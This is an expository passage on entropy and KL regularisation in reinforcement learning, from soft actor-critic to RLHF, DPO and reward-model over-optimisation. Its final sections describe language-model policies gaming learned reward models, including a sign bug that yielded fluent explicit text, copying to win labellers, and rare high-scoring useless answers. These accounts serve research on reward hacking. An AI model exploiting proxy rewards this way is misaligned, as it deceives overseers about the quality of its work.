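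Taking the exponential of the discriminator's output magnifies any error in it. If the output in the fork example is 5.6 instead of 4.6, the estimated ratio is 270 instead of 100. Without a limit on the adjustment to the reward, numerical errors stopped training, but making the limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect. In the glucose task, the discriminator's estimates were close to the exact ratios. Estimation should be harder in regions the reference policy almost never visits, because the discriminator has few or no examples of that policy there.

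### Convex reinforcement learning and state entropy

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the possible occupancy measures as a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, whose corners come from deterministic policies. An ordinary reward is linear on this shape, so some corner is always optimal. Convex reinforcement learning allows any convex cost on the occupancy measure. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) gives the example of imitation learning, where the cost is the KL divergence from an expert's occupancy measure. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) covers both the discounted and average-reward versions of convex reinforcement learning.

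Per-state penalties also belong to this class. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a convex regulariser on the action distributions gives a convex function of the occupancy measure. The same objective need not be convex in the policy, as *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* points out for the KL penalty. This is because changing the policy also changes how often it visits each state. The problem becomes convex after a change of variables, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls hidden convexity.

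An important example without a per-state form is maximising the entropy of the visited states, so that an agent explores its environment evenly. Random actions don't always achieve this. Suppose Forward moves an agent one cell along a corridor and Back returns it to the start. Choosing between them with equal probability gives the highest action entropy, but the agent then reaches the tenth cell in ten moves only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

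*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) solves this problem through a series of ordinary reward problems. At each round, the algorithm estimates d(s), the fraction of time the current mixture of policies spends in each state s. It then sets a reward of roughly −log d(s), up to a constant, so rarely visited states get a higher reward. A state visited half the time gets 0.69, and one visited 1% of the time gets 4.6. A standard planner finds a good policy for this reward, and the algorithm adds that policy to the mixture with a small weight.

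The agent uses the mixture by drawing one policy at the start of each run and following it throughout. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture comes within any chosen error of the best attainable value if the planning and the estimates of d(s) are accurate enough. For smooth objectives, the number of rounds needed for this guarantee doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth when a state's visit frequency is near zero, so they use a smoothed version, for which the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

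The last policy in the series may not explore well by itself. It may go straight to the states that earlier policies missed, and the even coverage comes from combining all the policies.

### What each penalty can express

Suppose a cleaning robot starts each day at the north or south door with equal probability, then chooses room 1 or room 2 and cleans it all day. We want it to divide its time equally between the rooms. It can do this by going from the north door to room 1 and from the south door to room 2, or the other way round. Both of these policies give higher state entropy than always choosing the same room.

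No per-state penalty can produce this ranking, whatever reward we add to it. The robot's score is the sum of a term for its choice at the north door and a term for its choice at the south door. The two policies that divide the time equally use each combination of door and room once between them, and so do the two that always choose the same room. Both pairs therefore have the same total score, so the first two policies can't both rank above the other two.

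Suppose a guard robot can use either of two doors into the same room, and we want its choice to be unpredictable. The robot visits the same states equally often whether it always uses the left door or chooses evenly between the two, so a penalty on state occupancy can't distinguish these policies. A per-state entropy bonus does distinguish them, because the entropy at the doors is 0 for the first policy and log 2 for the second.

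A function of state-action occupancy can express both preferences. The occupancy determines the policy's action probabilities, since π(a|s) = μ(s, a)/d(s) at every state the policy visits. Every per-state penalty is therefore a special case of such a function. The per-state form can't express some preferences, but a program can calculate its penalties one state at a time.

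## Soft actor-critic and penalties that only steer learning

The code for an entropy or KL term often looks much the same across training programs, but its effect on the final policy depends on how the program uses it. An entropy bonus can count towards the value of earlier actions, or it can affect only the update at the state where it arises. A KL penalty can penalise divergence from one fixed policy or from the policy at the previous update.

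In the Left/Right problem, Left leads to a reward of 1, and Right leads to a state with four actions that each give 0.8. With a coefficient of 0.5 and a uniform starting policy, the learner ends up in quite different places:

| Term | Final probability of Right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus in the return | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Entropy bonus at the current state only | 0.40 | 0.92 |
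| KL penalty towards the uniform policy | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| KL penalty towards the previous policy | approaches 0 | approaches 1 |

### Entropy in the return

Soft actor-critic includes the entropy bonus in the return, as the regularised objective does. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that most later work builds on. This version is designed for continuous actions such as joint torques, where a program can't sum over all the actions in the soft Bellman equation. One neural network, the critic, estimates Q(s, a). Another, the actor, outputs an action distribution for each state, usually a Gaussian. The program stores every transition in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so it can reuse old experience.

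For a stored transition from s to s' with reward r, the program draws a new action a' from the current policy at s' and computes a target for the critic:

y = r + γ(Q(s', a') − α log π(a'|s'))

It then moves Q(s, a) towards y. The term −α log π(a'|s') averages to α times the entropy at s', and Q(s', a') already includes the entropy of later states. In the Left/Right problem at α = 0.5, any action drawn after Right gives a target of 0.8 − 0.5 log(1/4) = 1.493, while Left gets a target of 1.

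The replay buffer stores rewards without the entropy term. The algorithm computes that term from the current policy each time it uses a transition, so old data remain usable as the policy changes. Haarnoja and colleagues also train two critics and use the lower estimate, because training the actor to maximise a critic's estimate tends to favour actions whose value the critic overestimates.

The actor's update minimises

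E[α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a)]

with actions drawn from π. As in the one-step problem, this means minimising the KL divergence from π to the softmax policy exp(Q(s, a)/α)/Z. The program never has to compute Z, because it doesn't affect the gradient. To get a gradient, the program writes the action as a function of the network's outputs and random noise, and then differentiates the critic with respect to the action. A Gaussian has only one peak, so if the softmax policy has several, the actor can't match it.

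Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, when the number of actions is finite, alternating exact versions of these two updates converges to the best regularised policy within the chosen class. The proof doesn't cover neural networks trained incrementally.

### Choosing the entropy instead of its price

A fixed α is hard to choose because its effect depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore replace the bonus with a constraint. The policy should maximise expected reward while keeping its average entropy at each step at or above a target H̄. The coefficient α becomes the Lagrange multiplier of this constraint, and the program adjusts it by minimising

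J(α) = E[−α log π(a|s) − αH̄]

The slope of J in α is the policy's average entropy minus the target. α rises when the entropy is below the target and falls when it is above.

In the choice between A and B, with rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy at α = 0.5 has an entropy of 0.365. With a target of 0.325, α falls to 0.455, where the best policy chooses A 90% of the time. If both rewards double, α settles at 0.910 and the policy stays the same. The designer now chooses how random the policy should be, and entropy beyond the target has no value.

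The constraint applies to the average over the states the policy visits, so entropy can be high in some states and low in others. An agent can therefore still benefit from visiting states with many actions. Suppose the target in the Left/Right problem is 0.5 at each of the two steps. The constraint on the first step alone would allow the agent to go Right as little as 20% of the time. But the policy has no entropy in the state after Left and at most log 4 in the state after Right, so the constraint on the second step requires the agent to go Right at least 36% of the time.

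The constraint and the bonus also differ in how a more flexible actor affects reward. *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) studies actors that combine several Gaussians. Under an entropy constraint, the best such mixture earns at least as much reward as the best single Gaussian. An entropy bonus doesn't guarantee this, because a more flexible policy can give up reward to gain entropy.

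### What soft actor-critic achieved

On simulated control benchmarks in 2018, soft actor-critic did about as well as existing methods on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones. DDPG, an earlier algorithm that also reuses old data but has a deterministic policy, made no progress on the Ant task or on either version of the Humanoid task. Tuning α automatically worked well across all the tasks, without a separate search for its value.

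The method needed little enough data to train on physical robots. Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, learned to walk in 160,000 steps, or about two hours. It trained only on flat ground but could also walk on a slope, push through wooden blocks and go down steps. A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve using camera images in 20 hours. Given the valve's position directly, it learned in 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that needs new data for each update.

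Haarnoja and colleagues attribute the walking robot's robustness to entropy maximisation, but their terrain test didn't include a policy trained without it. The benchmark comparisons don't isolate the effect of entropy maximisation either, because the algorithms differ in several other ways.

They also evaluated soft actor-critic on the benchmarks using the mean action, without the randomness that the objective rewards. This removes the direct loss of reward from acting randomly, but entropy still affects the values. In the Left/Right problem at α = 0.5, an agent that always takes its most likely first action still goes Right and earns 0.8.

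### Entropy only at the current state

A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm from 2016, also has an entropy bonus, but it estimates the value of each action from rewards alone. The bonus pushes the policy towards randomness at the states it visits, but does not reward actions for leading to states where the policy can be random later. Schulman and colleagues called this the naive bonus and described the version that includes entropy in the return as the proper one.

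We can find the missing term in the Left/Right problem. Let p be the probability of Right, and suppose the agent chooses evenly among the four actions after it. The regularised value is

J(p) = (1 − p) + 0.8p + αH(p) + αp log 4

where H(p) is the entropy of the first choice. Its slope is

−0.2 + α log((1 − p)/p) + α log 4

The local bonus leaves out the last term, α log 4, which is the entropy bonus the agent gains later if it goes Right. At α = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the full slope is 0.493, so the agent should go Right more often. The local slope is −0.2, so the update makes the agent go Right less often.

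In general, the gradient of the regularised objective is

∇J = Σ d(s) [Σ q(s, a) ∇π(a|s) + α∇H(π(·|s))]

where the outer sum runs over states, the inner sum over actions, and q includes later entropy as well as later rewards. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, give an equivalent formula. The local bonus keeps the second term but calculates q from rewards alone.

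The warehouse robot behaves similarly. At α = 0.1, it takes the main aisle with probability 0.648 when the bonus is in the return and 0.777 when the bonus is local. With the local bonus, it still sometimes takes the side aisle, but it no longer gains anything by coming back.

The local update isn't the gradient of any objective. In the Left/Right problem, raising p strengthens the entropy push on the choice after Right, because the agent reaches that choice more often. But the entropy of that later choice doesn't affect the push on p. If both pushes were partial derivatives of a single function, these two effects would have to be equal.

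Such an update can also stop at any of several policies. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues warn in *Leverage the Average* (2020) that this can happen when a method uses entropy to choose actions but leaves it out of the value estimates. They sort existing algorithms by this distinction. Soft actor-critic includes entropy in its value estimates, while softmax DQN, a variant of the game-playing algorithm DQN, does not.

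A local bonus with a constant coefficient steers learning and also leaves the final policy more random than the rewards alone would justify. It doesn't, however, reward the agent for seeking out states with many actions.

### A reference that moves with the policy

A KL penalty towards the previous policy limits how far each update can go. In the choice between A and B, let the starting policy take A with probability 0.1 and set β = 0.5. Each update gives

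π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) exp(r(a)/β)

so it multiplies the odds of A against B by 7.389. The probability of A goes from 0.1 to 0.451, then to 0.858, 0.978 and 0.997. If the reference stayed at the starting policy, solving the problem again would give 0.451 every time.

The difference arises because KL divergence and its slope are both zero when the new policy equals the old one. At a policy that no longer changes, the penalty therefore has no effect, and only the reward determines whether the policy moves. The coefficient β controls how fast the policy changes. The probability of A passes 0.9 after three updates at β = 0.5 and after 22 at β = 5.

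This update is called mirror descent. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the KL divergence of each update instead of penalising it. The policies within that limit form the trust region, where estimates made with the old policy's data are assumed to be reliable.

The starting policy and the number of updates can still affect the result. As with a fixed reference, equally good actions keep their starting proportions, and an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero. If training stops early, some of the penalty's effect remains. For example, three updates at β = 0.5 give exactly the same policy as solving one problem with the original reference and a coefficient of 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

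*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) deliberately uses this equivalence. Its method for exploring evenly includes a KL penalty that would bias the solution if the reference stayed fixed. The method updates the reference instead of lowering the coefficient, a technique introduced in 2012 as posterior policy iteration.

### Why small steps help when the values are wrong

With exact values, an agent could simply choose the best action at once, and the KL penalty would only slow it down. Vieillard and colleagues explain why slowing down helps when the value estimates contain errors. If the program starts from the uniform policy and q_0, q_1, …, q_k are its successive estimates, then repeated KL updates give

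π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ exp((q_0(s, a) + … + q_k(s, a))/β)

The policy depends on the sum of all the estimates so far, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

Suppose action A is better than action B by 0.1, but four successive estimates of the difference are 0.6, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.3. A program that acts only on the latest estimate would always take B. KL updates use the sum of the estimates, which is 0.4, so with β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the policy takes A with probability 0.69.

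In longer problems, Vieillard and colleagues bound how far the policy's values can fall below the optimal ones. At γ = 0.99, the standard bound without regularisation is 19,800 times a weighted average of the error sizes. With the KL penalty, the corresponding term is 200 times the size of the average error. If the errors are independent with mean zero, their average shrinks as training continues, and the policy approaches the optimum of the original problem.

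The disadvantage is a slower start, because the influence of the starting point falls only in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of updates, and a larger β slows this further. In small random test problems with one sampled transition per state and action at each update, the KL method converged but the unregularised method didn't.

This theory puts the KL penalty in the value estimates too, whereas TRPO leaves it out of them. It also assumes that each policy update is exact, which isn't true when the policy is a neural network.

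Many algorithms combine a moving KL penalty with an entropy bonus. In the choice between A and B with both coefficients at 0.5, the probability of A rises from 0.1 to 0.475, 0.721 and 0.814, then settles at 0.881. That is the best policy under the entropy bonus alone, so the KL penalty affects only how the policy gets there. Vieillard and colleagues prove the same for longer problems. When both terms are used, the program gives more weight to recent estimates when averaging, so errors no longer cancel completely.

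In their analysis, entropy alone brings no such benefit, because the error bound is essentially the same as without regularisation. If entropy alone does help, it must be for another reason.

The exact form of the trust region may matter less than keeping updates small. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) compares variants of PPO on FrozenLake, a small grid task. All scored between about 0.13 and 0.16, with or without an entropy bonus. This is a single easy test, which the paper treats as a sanity check.

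### Easing the search

People often explain the benefit of entropy as better exploration. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether it also makes the objective easier to optimise. They used a 5×5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another, and computed the gradient exactly, so learning didn't depend on sampling. About 25% of random starting points still led to the worse reward. When they added entropy to the reward and reduced the entropy's weight during training, none did.

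Ahmed and colleagues found that the original objective is almost flat near the policy that goes to the worse reward, and none of the random changes they tried there improved it. Many of those changes did improve the objective once the entropy bonus was added. The original objective also has a valley of poor policies on a straight line between the parameters of the two policies. Adding entropy and making the policies more random removed the valley. Because they judged the final policies by the original reward, this is evidence that a temporary bonus can help without changing the goal.

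They then trained policies on three simulated walking and running tasks. They set the standard deviation of the Gaussian policy directly instead of using a bonus, and turned the randomness off for evaluation. On Hopper and Walker2d, more random policies reached final rewards 2 to 8 times as high as those of policies with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best learning rate on these two tasks was 10 times larger at a standard deviation of 1 than at 0.1, which is consistent with a smoother objective. On HalfCheetah, all the policies ended with similar rewards.

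The grid result is easier to interpret than the walking result. In the walking tasks, a more random policy also collects more varied data, so a smoother objective may be only part of the explanation. Ahmed and colleagues ran only five training seeds per setting and caution against reading much into small differences.

### Changing the goal

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows the opposite effect with a continuous version of the Left/Right problem. An agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and the rest to a bad one. In the good state, the agent chooses again and gets a reward of 1 if its number is within 0.1 of zero, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, every action gives −1.

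Without the entropy term, the best policy goes to the good state and acts precisely. But with α = 1, the good state is worth less than the bad one. Its reward is higher by 2, but the agent can use only a tenth of the range of actions there, so the policy's entropy is lower by log 10, or about 2.30. At γ = 0.99, the first action has a soft value of −0.603 if it leads to the good state and −0.304 if it leads to the bad one.

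This difference is small, and the exact optimal policy for the regularised objective goes to the bad state only about 57% of the time. But a Gaussian actor has only one peak, and soft actor-critic centred it in the middle of the bad half, so it nearly always ended with a negative reward. PPO without an entropy bonus learned to go to the good state.

The preference reverses when α is below about 0.87. Zhang and colleagues point out that rescaling the rewards recreates the problem at any α. They also prove that any continuous-action problem can be given extra states that leave its original optimum unchanged but make the entropy-regularised optimum as bad as the worst policy. The general bound on lost reward doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a finite number of actions. The proof doesn't show that such problems are common.

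Zhang and colleagues tested how often this matters in practice by comparing soft actor-critic at α = 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus on six control tasks. Soft actor-critic did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm (Acrobot), getting around a wall (Obstacle2D) and hopping (Hopper). It learned to fly the quadrotor quickly with simplified dynamics but always failed with realistic ones.

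These algorithms differ in much more than entropy, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a second critic without the entropy term on the same data. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave its path, this second critic gave high values to a small set of actions that would steer the vehicle back. The soft critic gave higher values to actions that took the vehicle further away, towards states where the policy was more random.

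They then modified soft actor-critic to use the ordinary critic wherever it disagreed strongly with the soft one. This mostly corrected the behaviour of the vehicle and the quadrotor, which is stronger evidence that entropy had caused the failures than the comparison with PPO. Tuning α automatically helped on some of the difficult tasks, but never enough to beat PPO. It changes the coefficient in every state at once, while the difficulty lies in a few states that require precise actions.

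On Hopper, the same distortion helped. The soft critic led the robot to lean forward, which the ordinary critic gave a lower value than a stable pose at that stage of training. The riskier movement later led to higher rewards. In the wall task, PPO got stuck in front of the wall, where moving towards the goal earns an immediate reward.

### Reducing the bonus during training

These results suggest using entropy early, when it helps the search, and removing it later so that it doesn't change the goal. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the entropy coefficient during training so that the regularised objective approaches the original one. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, instead lower the target entropy. They were trying to explain why soft actor-critic did poorly with discrete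 actions, and tested their schedule on Atari games. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) also lowers the target entropy.

The timing of the reduction in α matters. In Zhang and colleagues' continuous example, the good state has the higher soft value only once α is below 0.87. If the policy has almost stopped visiting it by then, the program collects few new samples of the precise action that makes the state worth visiting.

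## Fine-tuning a language model towards human preferences

A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and each transition appends that token to the text. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token. In preference fine-tuning, a learned reward scores the finished answer, and a KL penalty at every token keeps the model close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Because the reference policy stays fixed, the penalty changes which policy is optimal.

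### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers fit one to human choices. A labeller reads a prompt x with two answers and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model r(x, y), learns scores that make these choices likely:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

If two answers' scores differ by 1, labellers should prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change these predictions.

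Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this approach to GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters. In two of their tasks, the model had to continue a book excerpt in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. They trained it with PPO on the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% of the time for descriptiveness. When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the model produced strings of repeated words.

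The penalty was meant to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy near text that the reward model could score reliably. In the style tasks it was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A coding error showed that the penalty can keep text fluent while the reward pushes its content in the wrong direction. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also changed the penalty in a way that kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

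Runs with the same β sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, so Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training in some experiments to reach a target divergence. Soft actor-critic similarly adjusts α to reach a target entropy. The targets were 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 nats for description. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Over 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token.

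*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used the same penalised reward to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Despite the KL penalty, some of the fine-tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by adding a term that rewards the model for giving high probability to text from its original training data.

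Up to a constant, this extra term is a KL penalty with its arguments swapped, KL(training text‖π). It covers text the policy would never write during fine-tuning. A per-state penalty can't directly preserve the model's behaviour on such text, because it applies only in states the policy visits.

### From tokens to whole answers

The penalty in the formula for R compares the probabilities of whole answers, but a program usually computes it token by token. The chain rule for KL divergence shows that the two versions agree on average. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

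log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t log(π(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t))

Here s_t is the prompt plus the tokens before y_t. Now average both sides over the answers that π writes. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over answers. For each term on the right, we can first average over the next token while keeping s_t fixed, which gives the KL divergence at that state. Averaging over the possible texts s_t then gives

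KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)) = E[Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_ref(·|s_t))]

Suppose the reference model answers a question with "Yes" or "No" equally often. It stops after "No" and adds a reason after "Yes" with probability 0.2. A new policy says "Yes" with probability 0.8 and adds a reason after "Yes" with probability 0.5. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.193 at the first token and 0.223 after "Yes". It reaches the second choice 80% of the time, so the expected total is 0.193 + 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.371.

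Computing the divergence over whole answers gives the same number. The new policy assigns probability 0.2 to "No", 0.4 to a bare "Yes" and 0.4 to "Yes" with a reason, while the reference assigns them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.2 log 0.4 + 0.4 log 1 + 0.4 log 4 = 0.371.

This equality requires γ = 1, which both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues used. The equality lets us treat fine-tuning as a single choice among a vast number of actions, one for each possible answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) includes the penalty in a modified reward, but that reward still depends on the policy.

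### The optimum as an updated model

The exponential form from the two-action example applies with answers in place of actions:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) stresses that this form follows from the objective and doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

Suppose an answer with a reason has a reward of 1, the other two answers have a reward of 0, and β = 0.5. The optimum raises the probability of giving a reason from 0.1 to 0.451. It also raises the probability that the first token is "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.695, because "Yes" leads to a state from which the rewarded answer is possible.

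Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence for each answer, and π* is the posterior. We can sample from this posterior without any training. We draw an answer from the reference model, keep it if it contains a reason, and otherwise keep it with probability exp(−1/0.5) = 0.135. If we reject it, we draw again. Of the answers we keep, 45.1% contain a reason, and each takes about 4.5 draws on average. A smaller β would lower the probability of keeping an answer without a reason.

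Korbak and colleagues support this view mainly with an argument about variety. Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the answers with the highest reward, even if exploration is perfect and the reward captures human preferences exactly. They call this distribution collapse. They argue that a language model should keep a spread of good answers, and that the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective does not include this aim. The KL penalty adds it by changing the task to approximating π*.

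They go further and attribute the method's success to matching a distribution rather than maximising reward. As evidence, they cite a method that isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning but gets comparable results by minimising a different divergence from a target distribution. This claim seems too strong, because the designer's preferences determine the target in both methods, so a good result doesn't show that the reward was unimportant.

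The Bayesian reading also describes the exact optimum, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises doubts about whether the result holds when developers control divergence by stopping training early. The reading also gives little help in choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Finally, it treats the reward model's scores as evidence, so if a bad answer gets a high score, Bayes' rule makes that answer more likely.

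### Removing the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same formula to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, so nobody can compute it for a real model. But it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the model of human choices uses only the difference between two rewards. When we substitute this expression into that model, Z(x) cancels:

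P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts π to make the labellers' choices as likely as possible under this formula. Every quantity in the formula is a probability that the program can compute from the two language models. In the example, the log ratio is 1.506 for the answer with a reason and −0.494 for "No". Half the difference between them is 1, which equals the difference in reward.

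The derivation assumes that the data determine the reward of every answer. If labellers only compare an answer that gives a reason against a bare "No", DPO fixes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities relative to the reference, but not the probabilities themselves. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.045 and 0.031, and says a bare "Yes" the other 92% of the time, fits the data as well as the optimum but earns less reward than the reference policy. The KL penalty would have ruled out this policy if all the rewards were known, but DPO applies the penalty only through the answers in its data.

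DPO also has the problem of a flawed proxy, because the log ratio now serves as the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that win rates under DPO-type methods also fall when a policy moves too far from the reference. Correcting for answer length didn't solve this and may have made it worse. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the win rates are themselves a proxy for human judgement.

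*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) fits the same log-ratio equation by least squares for agents that learn from runs generated by an older version of themselves, and uses that older version as the reference instead of the original model. The paper also shows that improving each token separately can lead to a different policy from improving the whole answer. In the example, saying "Yes" gives an expected reward of 0.2 under the reference model. If the update uses this average to choose the first token, the probability of an answer with a reason rises only to 0.388. To reach 0.451, the update must use the soft value after "Yes", 0.412, which accounts for the better choice of what comes next.

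### Measuring over-optimisation

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so a policy can raise its score without writing better answers. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarisation policies with a range of penalty coefficients and asking people to judge the summaries. With a strong penalty, fine-tuning improved the summaries. As they weakened it, human ratings fell even though the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

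Human labels are expensive, and measuring a whole curve takes many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

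They optimised with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The curves that fitted best were

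best-of-n: d(a − bd)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

with different constants a and b for each method and proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still held. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

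Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

KL divergence was a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can move a long way without affecting either reward, and a small change can have a large effect.

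In PPO runs with different penalty coefficients, a policy trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score at any given divergence than one trained without it, but no higher gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, so its effect resembled stopping training early. This fits the theory, in which the exact optimum has the highest proxy reward available at its divergence, but not necessarily the highest true reward.

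Early stopping is still useful if it comes before the peak, and a penalty is a simple way to choose where a run settles. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO limits the size of each update, which slows movement away from the original policy even when the explicit penalty is zero. Their comparison therefore doesn't show what happens without any restraint. The gold model has the same architecture as the proxies, so its disagreements with them may be milder than those between a reward model and people.

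The original labels can also be wrong, and neither a better reward model nor a KL penalty fixes that. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation tasks, the trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

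### When rare answers have enormous scores

How much a policy can gain from errors in the proxy score at a given divergence depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then a gain in true reward, so selecting harder for the proxy wastes effort but never lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a falling gold score must therefore have a cause other than such noise.

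A policy can also gain only a limited amount from errors that are normally distributed. If the errors have mean zero and standard deviation s under the reference policy, another policy can raise their average by at most s√(2 KL). For s = 1 and a divergence of 0.08 nats, this is 0.4. The same calculation may help explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to √KL during training, a question Korbak and colleagues leave open. When the scores are normally distributed, reward at the exact optimum rises in proportion to √KL, although a training run needn't pass through exact optima.

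Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal or an exponential distribution. Suppose the reference model writes a certain useless answer once in a million times, and the reward model gives it a score of 1,000 by mistake. Other answers score around 0. A policy that moves 1% of its probability to the useless answer has a divergence of

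0.01 log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 log 0.99 ≈ 0.08

and gains 10 in average proxy reward. It behaves like the reference model the other 99% of the time, so people would notice hardly any improvement.

If even rarer answers have even larger errors, the policy can make the same gain with less divergence. In the table, the reference probability falls with the square of the score, and the policy gains 10 in each row. The last column gives the χ² divergence.

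| Score of the useless answer | Reference probability | Probability under the new policy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 100 |

With errors like these and no upper limit on scores, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, yet are no better than it. If the scores instead follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, raising the average score by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

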